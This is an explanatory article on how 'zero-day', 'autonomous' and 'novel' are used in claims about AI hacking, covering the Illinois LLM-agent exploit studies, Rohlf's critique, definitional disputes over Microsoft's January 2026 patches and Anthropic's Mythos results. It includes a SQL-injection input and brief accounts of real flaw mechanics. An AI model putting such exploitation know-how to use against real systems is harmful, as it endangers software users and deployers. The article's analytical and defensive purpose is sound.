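# Disputed meanings of "zero-day", "autonomous" and "novel" in claims about AI hacking

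## Software flaws, exploits and AI hacking agents

AI hacking is the use of AI systems to find and exploit flaws in software. These systems are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to the same tools that human hackers use. Security teams use them to find and fix flaws early, while criminals and state-backed groups use them to break in.

Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have announced that AI systems exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities and hack "autonomously", and that particular results are "novel" or the first of their kind. Security practitioners have often replied that the announcements used these words outside their established meanings. The wording affects what readers conclude. Someone who reads that an AI system exploited a zero-day will probably assume that nobody had warned the defenders, but in one of the best-known tests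 every flaw was already listed in a public catalogue.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its makers did not intend. In an invented example, public libraries track loans with a program called Bramley. In 2022, one of Bramley's programmers makes a mistake while writing a new search box for the page where readers look up their own loans.

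| Date | What happens | Who knows of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | The company releases the version with the faulty search box | Nobody |
| January 2024 | A security researcher finds the flaw | The researcher |
| February 2024 | The researcher reports it to the company | The researcher and the company |
| March 2024 | The company confirms the report, obtains a CVE identifier and writes a patch | The same two, and whoever handles the identifier |
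| 9 April 2024 | The company releases the patch and the CVE entry appears | Anyone who reads the entry |
| June 2024 | Most libraries have installed the patch | Anyone who reads the entry |
| November 2024 | The last library, short of staff, installs it | Anyone who reads the entry, attackers included |

The company is the vendor in this example, and the libraries are deployers, which have to install the patch. Both terms appear in the guide to coordinated disclosure by CERT, a centre that has handled such cases for decades. From February to April the researcher and the vendor observe an embargo, keeping the flaw secret so that attackers do not learn of it before a fix exists. Embargoes can fail, and CERT warns both of leaks and of independent discovery, in which someone else finds the same flaw. That person may tell no one, so an attacker could have been reading Bramley's loan records since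 2023 without the company having any way to know. The right-hand column would then be wrong from that year on.

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, with an identifier and a short description. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an organisation authorised to assign identifiers, often the vendor itself, must publish the entry within 72 hours of disclosing the identifier. It should assign one whether or not a fix exists, so a published CVE is good evidence that a flaw is public but not that a patch is available. The identifier can also exist before the entry is published. In the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*, members of the programme's board distinguish reserved, published and rejected records. Bramley's record stays reserved until 9 April.

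Until the researcher's report in February, the vendor has had zero days to fix the flaw, which makes it a "zero-day" in the older, vendor-based sense. Rival definitions use different cutoffs. After 9 April, it is a one-day or n-day vulnerability, meaning an already disclosed flaw, usually with a patch that some systems have not yet installed.

Software flaws can become more dangerous after they are disclosed. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before public disclosure, for 312 days on average. Before disclosure, attacks on 15 of the 18 affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times. Repackaged copies of the same exploit may account for some of that growth, though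 Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains all of it. Their data cover 2008 to 2011, so the exact figures are dated, but organizations that delay patching still face more risk after a flaw is disclosed than before.

### Vulnerability, exploit and attack

An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that takes advantage of a vulnerability. An attack is an attempt to get into or damage a system without permission. NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, counts an attempt as an attack whether or not it succeeds.

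Bramley's vulnerability dates from March 2022. In January 2024 the researcher writes an exploit and runs it on a private copy of the program to convince the company that the problem is real. An attack takes place only if someone tries an exploit on a working library's records. Practitioners use the phrase "in the wild" only for attacks by real attackers on real targets.

Tests of AI systems stop at different points along this path. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, the AI system receives a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input need not do more than crash the program. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the system receives an input that already triggers the flaw and must produce a working exploit. This test covers 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, in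 the JavaScript engine V8 and in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. An attacker who can crash a program does not yet control it, so the number of flaws an AI system finds or triggers should not be reported as the number it can exploit.

### Classes of flaw and single instances

SQL injection is a class of flaw in which a program builds a database command partly from a user's input and fails to stop that input from acting as part of the command. Cross-site scripting is a class in which a program puts a user's input into a web page without neutralising it, so the input can run as code in another visitor's browser. The US non-profit MITRE includes both in its public list of such classes, SQL injection as *CWE-89* and cross-site scripting as *CWE-79*.

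The mistake in Bramley's search box is one instance of SQL injection, and it works like an example in CWE-89. When a reader called Ana searches her loans for *Emma*, the program asks the database for loans where the reader is Ana and the title is Emma. Suppose she types this instead:

`Emma' OR 'a'='a`

Her quotation mark closes the title early, and the rest of her text becomes part of the command. The database looks for loans where the reader is Ana and the title is Emma, or where "a" equals "a". The last condition is always true, so Ana sees every reader's loans.

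Knowing a class of flaw can help an attacker a great deal. According to MITRE, attackers in 2008 compromised a large number of web servers with a single SQL injection string, which worked against many different programs. But knowing the class does not protect defenders, who still have to find each instance. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, give the example of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Specialists had known of the class since at least 2011, but ten years later attackers used an instance of it in a major hack of Microsoft.

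An AI system may have been trained on thousands of textbook examples of SQL injection and still be the first to find the SQL injection flaw in Bramley. Whether that find counts as "new" depends on whether the speaker means the type of flaw or the specific flaw.

### How researchers test AI agents

Most of the disputed results concern agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that the result of each action informs the next. For example, the model might request a web page, get an error message back, and use it to choose the next input.

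Zhu and colleagues at the University of Illinois ran one of the tests that later critics discussed most. They took 14 vulnerabilities in web software, all with CVE entries from February to May 2024, and set up the vulnerable programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where attacks could not harm real users. Their system used a team of agents, in which a planner explored the site, a manager picked specialists for particular classes of flaw, and the specialists tried to break in. Each specialist had a command line, file tools and a browser it could operate through code. The specialist in SQL injection also had sqlmap, an existing program that automates such attacks.

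The researchers gave each specialist agent five or six documents about its class of flaw, along with extras such as a user account where an attack needed one. They withheld the description of the flaw itself and checked that the agents did not look it up with a search engine.

These choices about what the agent is given at the start affect the results a good deal, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing them. Without the documents, the success rate of single attempts fell by a factor of 2.1. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), another sandbox test on web applications, agents exploited up to 13% of the vulnerabilities without a description of the flaw and 25% with one.

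Deciding whether an agent has succeeded also takes judgement. Zhu and colleagues confirmed each exploit by reading the agents' logs by hand. In the logs for flusity-CMS, a website program, the agent specialising in cross-site scripting logged in on its first run, listed some ideas and stopped. On the second run it planted a script in a post and published it, which was genuine cross-site scripting but not the instance in the CVE entry. It exploited the catalogued flaw, in the program's gallery feature, only on the third run. The second run would count as a success for an attacker, who could use either flaw, but as a failure in a test of whether the agent can find a particular one.

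**Knowledge cutoff.** A model trained on a CVE entry might recall the answer. Researchers guard against this by testing models on post-cutoff vulnerabilities, which were publicly disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. All 14 flaws in the Illinois test were post-cutoff for the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that Zhu and colleagues used. If the developer's date was right, the model could not have memorised the entries, but anyone could have read them online.

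**Pass at 5** is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts, and pass at 1 is the success rate of single attempts. Researchers let an agent try each task more than once because language models do not behave the same way every time. Suppose an agent makes five attempts on each of ten flaws. It exploits one flaw five times, another twice, two more once each, and the other six never. Its pass at 5 is 40%, because it exploited four of the ten flaws, and its pass at 1 is 18%, because nine of its 50 attempts worked.

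The best version of the Illinois system had a success rate of 42% when allowed five attempts (pass at 5) and 18% when allowed one (pass at 1). Two conventional scanning tools, ZAP and MetaSploit, exploited none of the 14 flaws. Zhu and colleagues treat pass at 5 as the main measure because an attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Pass at 1 is the better measure when a defender is watching for break-ins, because four failures might alert the defender and end the operation before the fifth attempt.

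A method that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can succeed reliably over many. If each attempt on a flaw succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes how the researcher Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. Eight runs correctly identified a vulnerability that later received a CVE identifier. At 8% per run, five runs would find the flaw about 34% of the time, and 100 runs would almost never miss it. Heelan had picked out the relevant code, explained how it worked and told the model which class of flaw to look for. A person or a program still had to separate the eight correct answers from the other 92.

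### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI systems now find unknown flaws in real software and build working exploits, both in tests and in the wild. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, December 2026) reports flaws in macOS, Linux and the compiler for the Rust programming language. In November 2026, Oracle issued a critical patch for Java after an AI model found flaws in it, according to *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (TechSpot, 2026). *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built 948 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of $1.2 million. Attackers also have such tools. Google found that they run teams of agents in real intrusions, according to *AI Framework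 Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026). The disputes of 2024 are now history, of interest for what the evidence supported at the time and how people worded it.

The same questions of wording apply to the newest results. About a third of the flaws in OpenAI's Linux run were already under public discussion, as Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Whether a flaw counts as "unknown" therefore depends on whose knowledge is considered. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. Neither the reporter nor the models did it alone, so whether an AI system hacked "autonomously" depends on whose help is counted. A flaw that nobody has seen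 before may still belong to a class that textbooks cover, and whether it is "novel" depends on what it is compared with.

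## What "zero-day" means to security practitioners

According to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*, "zero-day" originally referred to the time since a program's release, and zero-day software was software that hackers had stolen from a developer's systems before release. The term later spread to the flaws that made such thefts possible and to the time vendors had to fix them. Security practitioners now use it for vulnerabilities, exploits and attacks, but they disagree about when it applies.

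### Rival definitions since 2012

Most definitions of "zero-day" require someone to be unaware of the flaw, but they differ on who that is and on whether an exploit must exist.

Bilge and Dumitras, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), defined a zero-day attack as one that exploits a vulnerability not yet disclosed to the public, because defenders can do almost nothing against such an attack. The vendor cannot patch an unknown flaw, and antivirus products cannot recognise the attack by its signature, a pattern taken from earlier attacks. But the definition is broader than this reasoning supports, since it also covers undisclosed flaws that the vendor knows about and may already be patching.

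In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) wrote that "zero-day" refers to the number of days a vendor has known about the vulnerability, which is the vendor-based sense. RAND's summary of the same report describes zero-day vulnerabilities as those with no publicly released patch or fix. Only the summary's definition covers a flaw that the vendor knows about but has not yet patched, such as Bramley's search-box flaw during its embargo.

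In June 2024, readers quoted both the 2012 definition and RAND's count of days while arguing in the comments on *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2024), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier. The post was about the Illinois test, in which "zero-day" meant a flaw unknown to the AI agent.

According to a 2026 blog post by the security company Fortra, "zero-day" originally meant an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability. The post cites Wikipedia's wording from 2013. It says people then began to use the term for any vulnerability disclosed without a patch, whether or not an exploit existed. In the latest usage it describes, a zero-day is any vulnerability without a patch, even one that nobody has disclosed.

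These meanings probably overlapped in time more than Fortra's sequence suggests. RAND's 2017 summary was close to the broadest of them. Krebs on Security (2021), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, still used a narrow one that requires attackers to be actively exploiting an unpatched flaw.

Some of the disagreement comes from whether "zero-day" describes an attack, which involves an exploit, or a vulnerability, which can exist without one. Fortra notes that Wikipedia's page on the zero-day attack now redirects to its page on the zero-day vulnerability, where the definition does not require an exploit.

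### Current wording at agencies and companies

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *zero day attack* in its glossary as an attack that exploits a "previously unknown" flaw in hardware, firmware or software. The definition does not specify who must have been unaware of the flaw.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, applies the term based on when attackers first exploited a flaw. Its *2023 Top Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, written with the FBI, the NSA and foreign partners, found that attackers had first exploited most of that year's top vulnerabilities as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022. NSA (2024) gave the 2023 figure as 11 of 15 and described a zero-day as an unknown vulnerability in a computer system. Under this usage, attackers can exploit the same flaw as a zero-day in March and as an n-day in May.

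Other glossaries join several meanings with "or". *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's state technology agency, VITA, covers flaws that are unknown to others, undisclosed to the vendor, or without a fix. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces a 2020 definition from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US government panel, that covers any "unknown or undisclosed" vulnerability. Such broad wording is acceptable in a glossary but does little to help readers interpret a headline.

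Microsoft has published at least two definitions. Its *What Is a Zero-Day Vulnerability Exploit?* (2022) uses the term to refer to the time a developer has to fix a flaw it has just learned of. *Mitigate zero-day vulnerabilities*, the documentation for Microsoft's security product Defender, defines a zero-day as a flaw with no official patch and no public information about it, whether or not the software's publisher knows about it. Defender tags such flaws "zero day" until a patch comes out.

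Microsoft also uses "zero-day" for flaws that are already public. In *A shared responsibility* (May 2026), it complained that researchers had publicly disclosed several "zero-day vulnerabilities" without telling the company first. The public had the details and, in some cases, according to Microsoft, working demonstration code. The lack of a patch seems to have been enough for Microsoft to use the term.

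Google's Threat Intelligence Group has one of the narrowest definitions. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count a vulnerability as a zero-day only if somebody maliciously exploited it in the wild before a patch was publicly available. They counted 90 for 2025, 78 for 2024 and 100 for 2023. All 90 had patches by the time of the report, so Google's label, unlike Defender's tag, is permanent. The report uses a different phrase, "previously unknown security flaws", for what AI agents might find and help to fix.

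A definition based on attacks has its own weakness because it misses attacks that nobody notices. Charrier and colleagues say their figures cover only detected and disclosed cases. They believe their count for edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, is too low because most of these devices cannot run the software that would detect an intrusion.

### How many zero-days were in Microsoft's January 2026 release?

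Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Journalists and security companies then report how many of the patched flaws were zero-days. For January 2026, Fortra found that different outlets had reported one, two or three zero-days. Microsoft's data, which Fortra collected, marked three flaws as either publicly disclosed or already exploited.

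| Flaw | Public before the patch? | Known attacks before the patch? | Counts that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-20805, in the Desktop Window Manager | No | Yes | One, two and three |
| CVE-2026-21265, in Secure Boot | Yes | No | Two and three |
| CVE-2023-31096, in a modem driver | Yes | No | Three only |

Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, January 2026 Edition* (2026) used the term "zero-day" for only one flaw. It is in the Desktop Window Manager, the part of Windows that arranges windows on the screen, and it lets an attacker learn where code sits in the computer's memory. Windows shuffles those locations to make other attacks unreliable, so an attacker who knows them can combine this flaw with a second one to take over the machine more reliably. Microsoft rated the flaw below "critical", but attacks using it had been confirmed.

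Tenable's *Microsoft's January 2026 Patch Tuesday Addresses 113 CVEs (CVE-2026-20805)* (2026) counted two zero-days, adding the Secure Boot flaw. Secure Boot checks the software that starts a computer, and it relies on certificates from 2011 that were due to expire in June and October 2026. Devices without the replacement certificates would stop receiving Secure Boot fixes. Tenable left out the modem driver because MITRE, not Microsoft, had assigned its CVE identifier. That reason is administrative and unrelated to how dangerous the flaw was or who knew of it.

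SecPod's *Three Zero-Days, 114 Flaws Fixed* (2026) counted three zero-days in Microsoft's January 2026 Patch Tuesday, defining a zero-day as a flaw that was either publicly disclosed or actively exploited before a patch was available. CrowdStrike's *January 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) also reported three. SC World gave the same total but was much more informative, separating one "actively exploited" zero-day from two "publicly disclosed" ones. One of the three flaws was in an old modem driver that had shipped with Windows for decades. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Fixes Three Zero-Days on Busy Patch Tuesday* (2026) described it under the heading "A Zero Day From 2023".

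In the vendor-based sense, the two publicly disclosed flaws were not zero-days. Microsoft had issued replacement certificates for Secure Boot in 2023. The modem flaw and a detailed account by the researcher who found it had been public for more than two years. The Desktop Window Manager flaw qualifies if attackers were using it before Microsoft learned of it.

The term "publicly disclosed" is also open to interpretation. Zero Day Initiative's *The January 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), from a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, notes that the Secure Boot flaw was public only in the sense that Microsoft had published information about it months earlier. It also says Microsoft should have marked another modem flaw, CVE-2024-55414, as public because press articles had already described it. Including that flaw would bring the count under SecPod's rule to four.

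The broadest sense of "zero-day", any flaw without a patch, gives a far larger number. The Zero Day Initiative counted 112 new CVEs in Microsoft's own products that month, and practically all of them were zero-days by that definition on the Monday.

### Hard cases

Bramley's search box can show where five of the definitions part. The cases in the table are alternative histories of the same flaw.

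| Case | The vendor is unaware | Someone attacks an undisclosed flaw | The flaw is public and has no patch | The flaw has no patch | Someone attacks in the wild before a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found the flaw (2023) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| The researcher has reported it, and nobody has attacked (March 2024) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The researcher publishes it without warning the vendor, and nobody has attacked | Until publication | No | Yes | Yes | No |
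| A patch exists, but one library has not installed it (October 2024) | No | No | No | No | No |
| An attacker is secretly reading loan records, and nobody else knows (2023) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the vendor-based sense, even a flaw that nobody has found counts as a zero-day, because the vendor has had zero days to fix it. Nearly every program has such a flaw, which makes this sense awkwardly broad. One of Schneier's readers objected that a flaw becomes a zero-day only when somebody discovers it. That restriction is sensible, and most speakers probably assume it, since nobody can count undiscovered flaws.

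Once the researcher has reported the flaw, only the broadest definition still applies. This case matters for AI because it is what usually happens when a company uses an AI system to find flaws and reports them responsibly. The vendor didn't know about the flaw until the report arrived, and people still call it a zero-day afterwards, meaning that it was one at the time of discovery.

When a researcher publishes a flaw without warning, attackers and the vendor learn of it at the same time, as happened to Microsoft in May 2026. Trend Micro's *Security 101* also uses the term for flaws that have no patch, even if they are already public and the vendor knows about them. The risk is high, but it differs from that of a secret attack because defenders who read the news can at least switch off the affected feature.

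Under every definition in use, an attack on a library that has not installed an available patch exploits an n-day rather than a zero-day, even if the library's staff have never heard of the flaw. The damage to them would be the same as from a zero-day.

Most people picture a secret attack when they hear the term "zero-day". A definition that covers only public flaws without a patch would leave out this case, which is the most alarming one. SecPod's rule includes it by covering flaws that attackers have exploited or somebody has disclosed.

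### The argument for a strict meaning

Fortra argues that the term works as an alarm because a generation of system administrators learned to treat a zero-day as the worst case. If it covers every unpatched flaw, they can't tell from it what to do first. Fortra writes, "If everything is a zero-day, then nothing is." It prefers the original meaning, an exploit for an unknown vulnerability, but would accept a compromise that covered disclosed vulnerabilities without a patch. It praised the outlets that had counted one zero-day in January.

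The security company BeyondTrust made a similar case in an article republished by NSS. It argues that overusing the term makes security teams less responsive to it, so real zero-days get less urgent attention and less budget. It attributes the overuse to journalists seeking attention, vendors trying to sell products, and breached companies suggesting that no defence would have worked.

This argument is convincing for someone who has to decide which of 112 patches to install first. The January count of one zero-day included only the flaw that attackers were already using, while a count of three also included an expiring certificate that Microsoft itself thought attackers were unlikely to exploit.

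The argument is weaker where Fortra plays down flaws that have no exploit, writing that many people would see no risk in them at all. But defenders often cannot tell whether an exploit exists, and exploits now take less time to write, as OpenAI's Linux run showed. Microsoft knew of working exploit code for the January modem flaw, although it had no evidence of attacks. A Rapid7 researcher told Krebs on Security that the public write-up and Microsoft's removal of a similar driver in 2025 had given attackers strong hints about where to look.

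Supporters of a strict meaning also use at least three different definitions. Fortra's original sense requires an exploit but not an attack on a real target, while Google requires such an attack. BeyondTrust requires that the vendor did not know of the flaw, that attackers are potentially exploiting it, and that it is public. Under that definition, a flaw that an attacker keeps secret becomes a zero-day only when someone makes it public. BeyondTrust's closing advice then drops the requirement that the flaw be public and changes "potentially" to "actively".

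### Claude Mythos Preview and the label "zero-day"

Fortra's main example of misuse of the term is Anthropic, which announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company used the model to find "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

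Fortra objects to the label "zero-day", not to the results, which it calls impressive. In its view, Anthropic used the broadest meaning, any vulnerability without a patch, to get more attention.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing announcement defines zero-days as flaws previously unknown to the software's developers, which is the vendor-based sense. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day, defines them as "undiscovered" vulnerabilities, and later as bugs not previously known to exist. None of these definitions mentions patches. A flaw that a vendor knew about and was still fixing would be a zero-day in the sense Fortra describes, but not under Anthropic's definitions.

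The vendor-based wording is easier to support because a vendor can check its records to see whether it knew of a flaw, but nobody can show that no attacker had found it. Bilge and Dumitras identified flaws that attackers had used for months before disclosure. Anthropic looked for unknown flaws partly because the model could not simply be remembering them from its training data.

For most of the search, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to test its guesses. Many copies ran at once, each starting from a different file, and a final copy discarded reports that were valid but trivial. Human specialists then checked the most severe reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

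Several of the results show how much one label can cover:

- **OpenBSD.** The model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines running this security-focused operating system from a distance. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. With a start value about 2^31 away from the real ones, the arithmetic overflows, and the system concludes that the same number is both below the gap and above everything received so far. It deletes the only gap on the list, tries to attach a new one to an entry that no longer exists, and crashes.
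- **FFmpeg.** This widely used video software had a 16-year-old flaw. It numbers the slices of each video frame and reserves the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". A frame with 65,536 slices contains a real slice with that number, which confuses the program into writing outside its memory. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought that a working exploit would be hard to build.
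- **FreeBSD.** The model found a 17-year-old flaw in this operating system's file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of the server. The service copied up to 400 bytes into a space with room for 96.
- **Linux.** The model wrote exploits that turn an ordinary user into an administrator, in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. It also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit.
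- **Firefox.** The model built 181 working exploits for flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, where Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. Mozilla had already patched these flaws in the next version of Firefox, so they were n-days.

The OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD flaws were zero-days in the vendor-based sense when the model found them. The FreeBSD exploit also fits the original meaning that Fortra wants to restore, an exploit for a previously unknown vulnerability. Fortra's criticism therefore applies most to the headline number, which counts vulnerabilities whether or not the model could exploit them. Under Google's definition, finding a flaw in an isolated test does not make it a zero-day, however serious it is.

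The headline number was also partly a projection. When Anthropic published it, professional reviewers had checked 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89%, and to within one level for 98%. Carlini and colleagues inferred that, if the pattern held, the remaining reports would include over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. Vendors had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic withheld the details of nearly all of them. For some, it published cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of documents, so that others could later confirm it had those documents in April. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

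The search of OpenBSD that found the 27-year-old flaw took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. For FFmpeg, several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

### Was it misuse?

The best reply to Fortra is that the term never had one agreed meaning. By 2017, published definitions variously depended on whether the vendor knew about the flaw, whether it had been publicly disclosed, and whether a patch existed. Two of these definitions appeared in the same RAND report. In 2024, one of Schneier's readers insisted that security professionals recognise only the original interpretation, and others disagreed. One of them argued that a flaw must remain a zero-day until a patch exists, because otherwise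 it would stop being one as soon as anyone discovered it.

Anthropic's usage is also common among specialists. SNIA's *zero-day vulnerability*, an entry in a storage industry dictionary, defines the term as a flaw unknown to the vendor, whether or not malware has exploited it. Happe also gives a vendor-based definition, and in 2025 used "zero-day" for the Linux flaw that Sean Heelan found with OpenAI's o3, which was discovered through research rather than an attack. The trade press used Anthropic's wording without objection, as in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*.

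Fortra is probably right that the broad sense is less useful to defenders, even if it is common. But "misuse" is too strong a word, because Anthropic defined the term in both documents and used it in a sense that RAND had published nine years earlier. The bigger problem is that readers may compare counts based on different definitions. Google counted 90 zero-days in all of 2025, each a flaw that attackers had used against real targets. Anthropic announced thousands after a few weeks of testing, but these were flaws that its model had found before the vendors did.

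## When "zero-day" means newer than the model's training data

Practitioners' definitions of "zero-day" depend on what vendors, attackers or the public know about a flaw. In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois began basing the term on the information available to an AI agent. In their usage, a flaw fully described in the public catalogue is still a zero-day if the entry appeared after the model's training data ended and nobody gave the agent the description. Some of the flaws in their zero-day paper also appear in a paper on one-day vulnerabilities that the same group had published two months earlier.

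### The one-day test of April 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. They ranged from cross-site scripting in WordPress plugins to a flaw in runc, a program that runs other software in isolated containers. The researchers gave GPT-4's knowledge cutoff as 6 November 2023, which put 11 of the 15 after the cutoff.

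Their agent was only 91 lines of code. It connected the model to a web browser, a command line, a file editor, a code interpreter and web search results. The model was also given the CVE description of the flaw. With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, which is the 87% the paper became known for. Individual attempts succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none of the flaws. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 post-cutoff flaws, so memorised catalogue entries cannot account for most of its successes.

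Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7%, down from 87% with them. Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The drop fits that conclusion, but GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the main obstacle, it should have exploited most of them, so the descriptions seem to have helped with more than finding the flaw.

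### Could the agent have looked up the answers?

In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, security researcher Rohlf (2024) suggested that the agent may have found ready-made exploits online, since it could search the web and a CVE description is enough to find an exploit if one exists. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. The US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to each of them, and its page was often the first Google result. Most of the exploits were a few lines long. For a flaw in alf.io, a ticket reservation system, the exploit appeared to consist of requesting one web address and reading a secret key from the reply.

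Rohlf also tried giving GPT-4 only a CVE description. The model failed because the exploit needed a technical detail that was in the public exploits but not in the description. On Rohlf's account, the Illinois agent was combining existing material, which is useful automation but doesn't prove that GPT-4 could write an exploit. That would also explain the fall to 7%, because an agent without the description would not know which exploit to search for.

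The knowledge cutoff does not answer this objection, because it limits what a model learns in training but not what it can find with a search engine. Of the 15 flaws, 11 were newer than the cutoff and 11 had public exploits, so at least seven must belong to both groups. The agent could have read about those seven online even though its training data did not cover them.

Retrieval probably does not explain all of GPT-4's successes, though. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws, and Rohlf had found no public exploit for at least two of them. He also showed only that the agent could have copied exploits. One could tell from the agent's logs whether it did, but Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts for ethical reasons, and according to Rohlf they released no code or model outputs either. Rohlf thought this secrecy was pointless because defenders should assume that attackers already have similar tools.

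Other practitioners were at least as critical. Koshy (2024) recommended the critique to the security mailing list Dailydave in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*. The technology news site The Stack showed the Illinois paper to Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, who replied that it "shows no real evidence".

That goes too far, because an attacker whose agent downloads a public exploit, adapts it and breaks into an unpatched system has still broken in. The 87% result is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could do this in a sandbox, but weak evidence that it could work out an exploit from a description, which is what many readers probably took from the title.

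Better evidence on that point came in June 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches. A patch shows which lines the programmers changed, but the attacker still has to work out what was wrong with the old code and how to exploit it.

### The same flaws under a new label

All four researchers from the one-day paper worked on the group's next paper, the "teams" paper, which first appeared as a preprint in June 2024. This time the researchers withheld the descriptions and checked by hand that the agents did not look the flaws up, which ruled out the route Rohlf had pointed out. They described the 14 vulnerabilities in the test as zero-days.

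Four of the 14 vulnerabilities came from the one-day paper. They were in alf.io, the accounting program LedgerSMB, the website program flusity-CMS and the application Travel Journal. All four had been in the public catalogue since February. The researchers called them one-days in April, when the agent could read their descriptions, and zero-days in June, when it could not.

Withholding the description made the task much harder. The April agent, which had the description, exploited the alf.io flaw, but the team of agents, working without it, never did. The flaw depends on an address that appears nowhere on the site or in alf.io's public documentation. If Rohlf is right that the exploit amounts to requesting that address, almost all of the difficulty was in finding it.

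Zhu and colleagues describe zero-days in several ways in the published version. In the abstract, they are vulnerabilities "unknown to the agent ahead of time". In the introduction, the zero-day setting is one in which the agent gets no description. The background section defines them as flaws unknown to the deployer of the system and admits that the term varies from source to source. Finally, the section on the test set requires every flaw to be newer than the model's cutoff, so that the zero-day setting is valid. The choice among these wordings changes the count completely:

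| Meaning of "zero-day" | How many of the 14 qualify? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The CVE entry is newer than the model's training data | 14 | OpenAI gave December 2023 as the end of the data, and the entries date from February to May 2024 |
| The agent has no description of the flaw | 14 | The researchers withheld the descriptions |
| The deployer does not know of the flaw | None | The researchers were the deployers and had installed the faulty versions on purpose |
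| The vendor does not know of the flaw | None | Every flaw was already in the public catalogue |

Practitioners' broadest definition of "zero-day" is any flaw without a patch. Some of the 14 flaws might meet it, but Zhu and colleagues list only each flaw's date and severity, not whether it had a patch.

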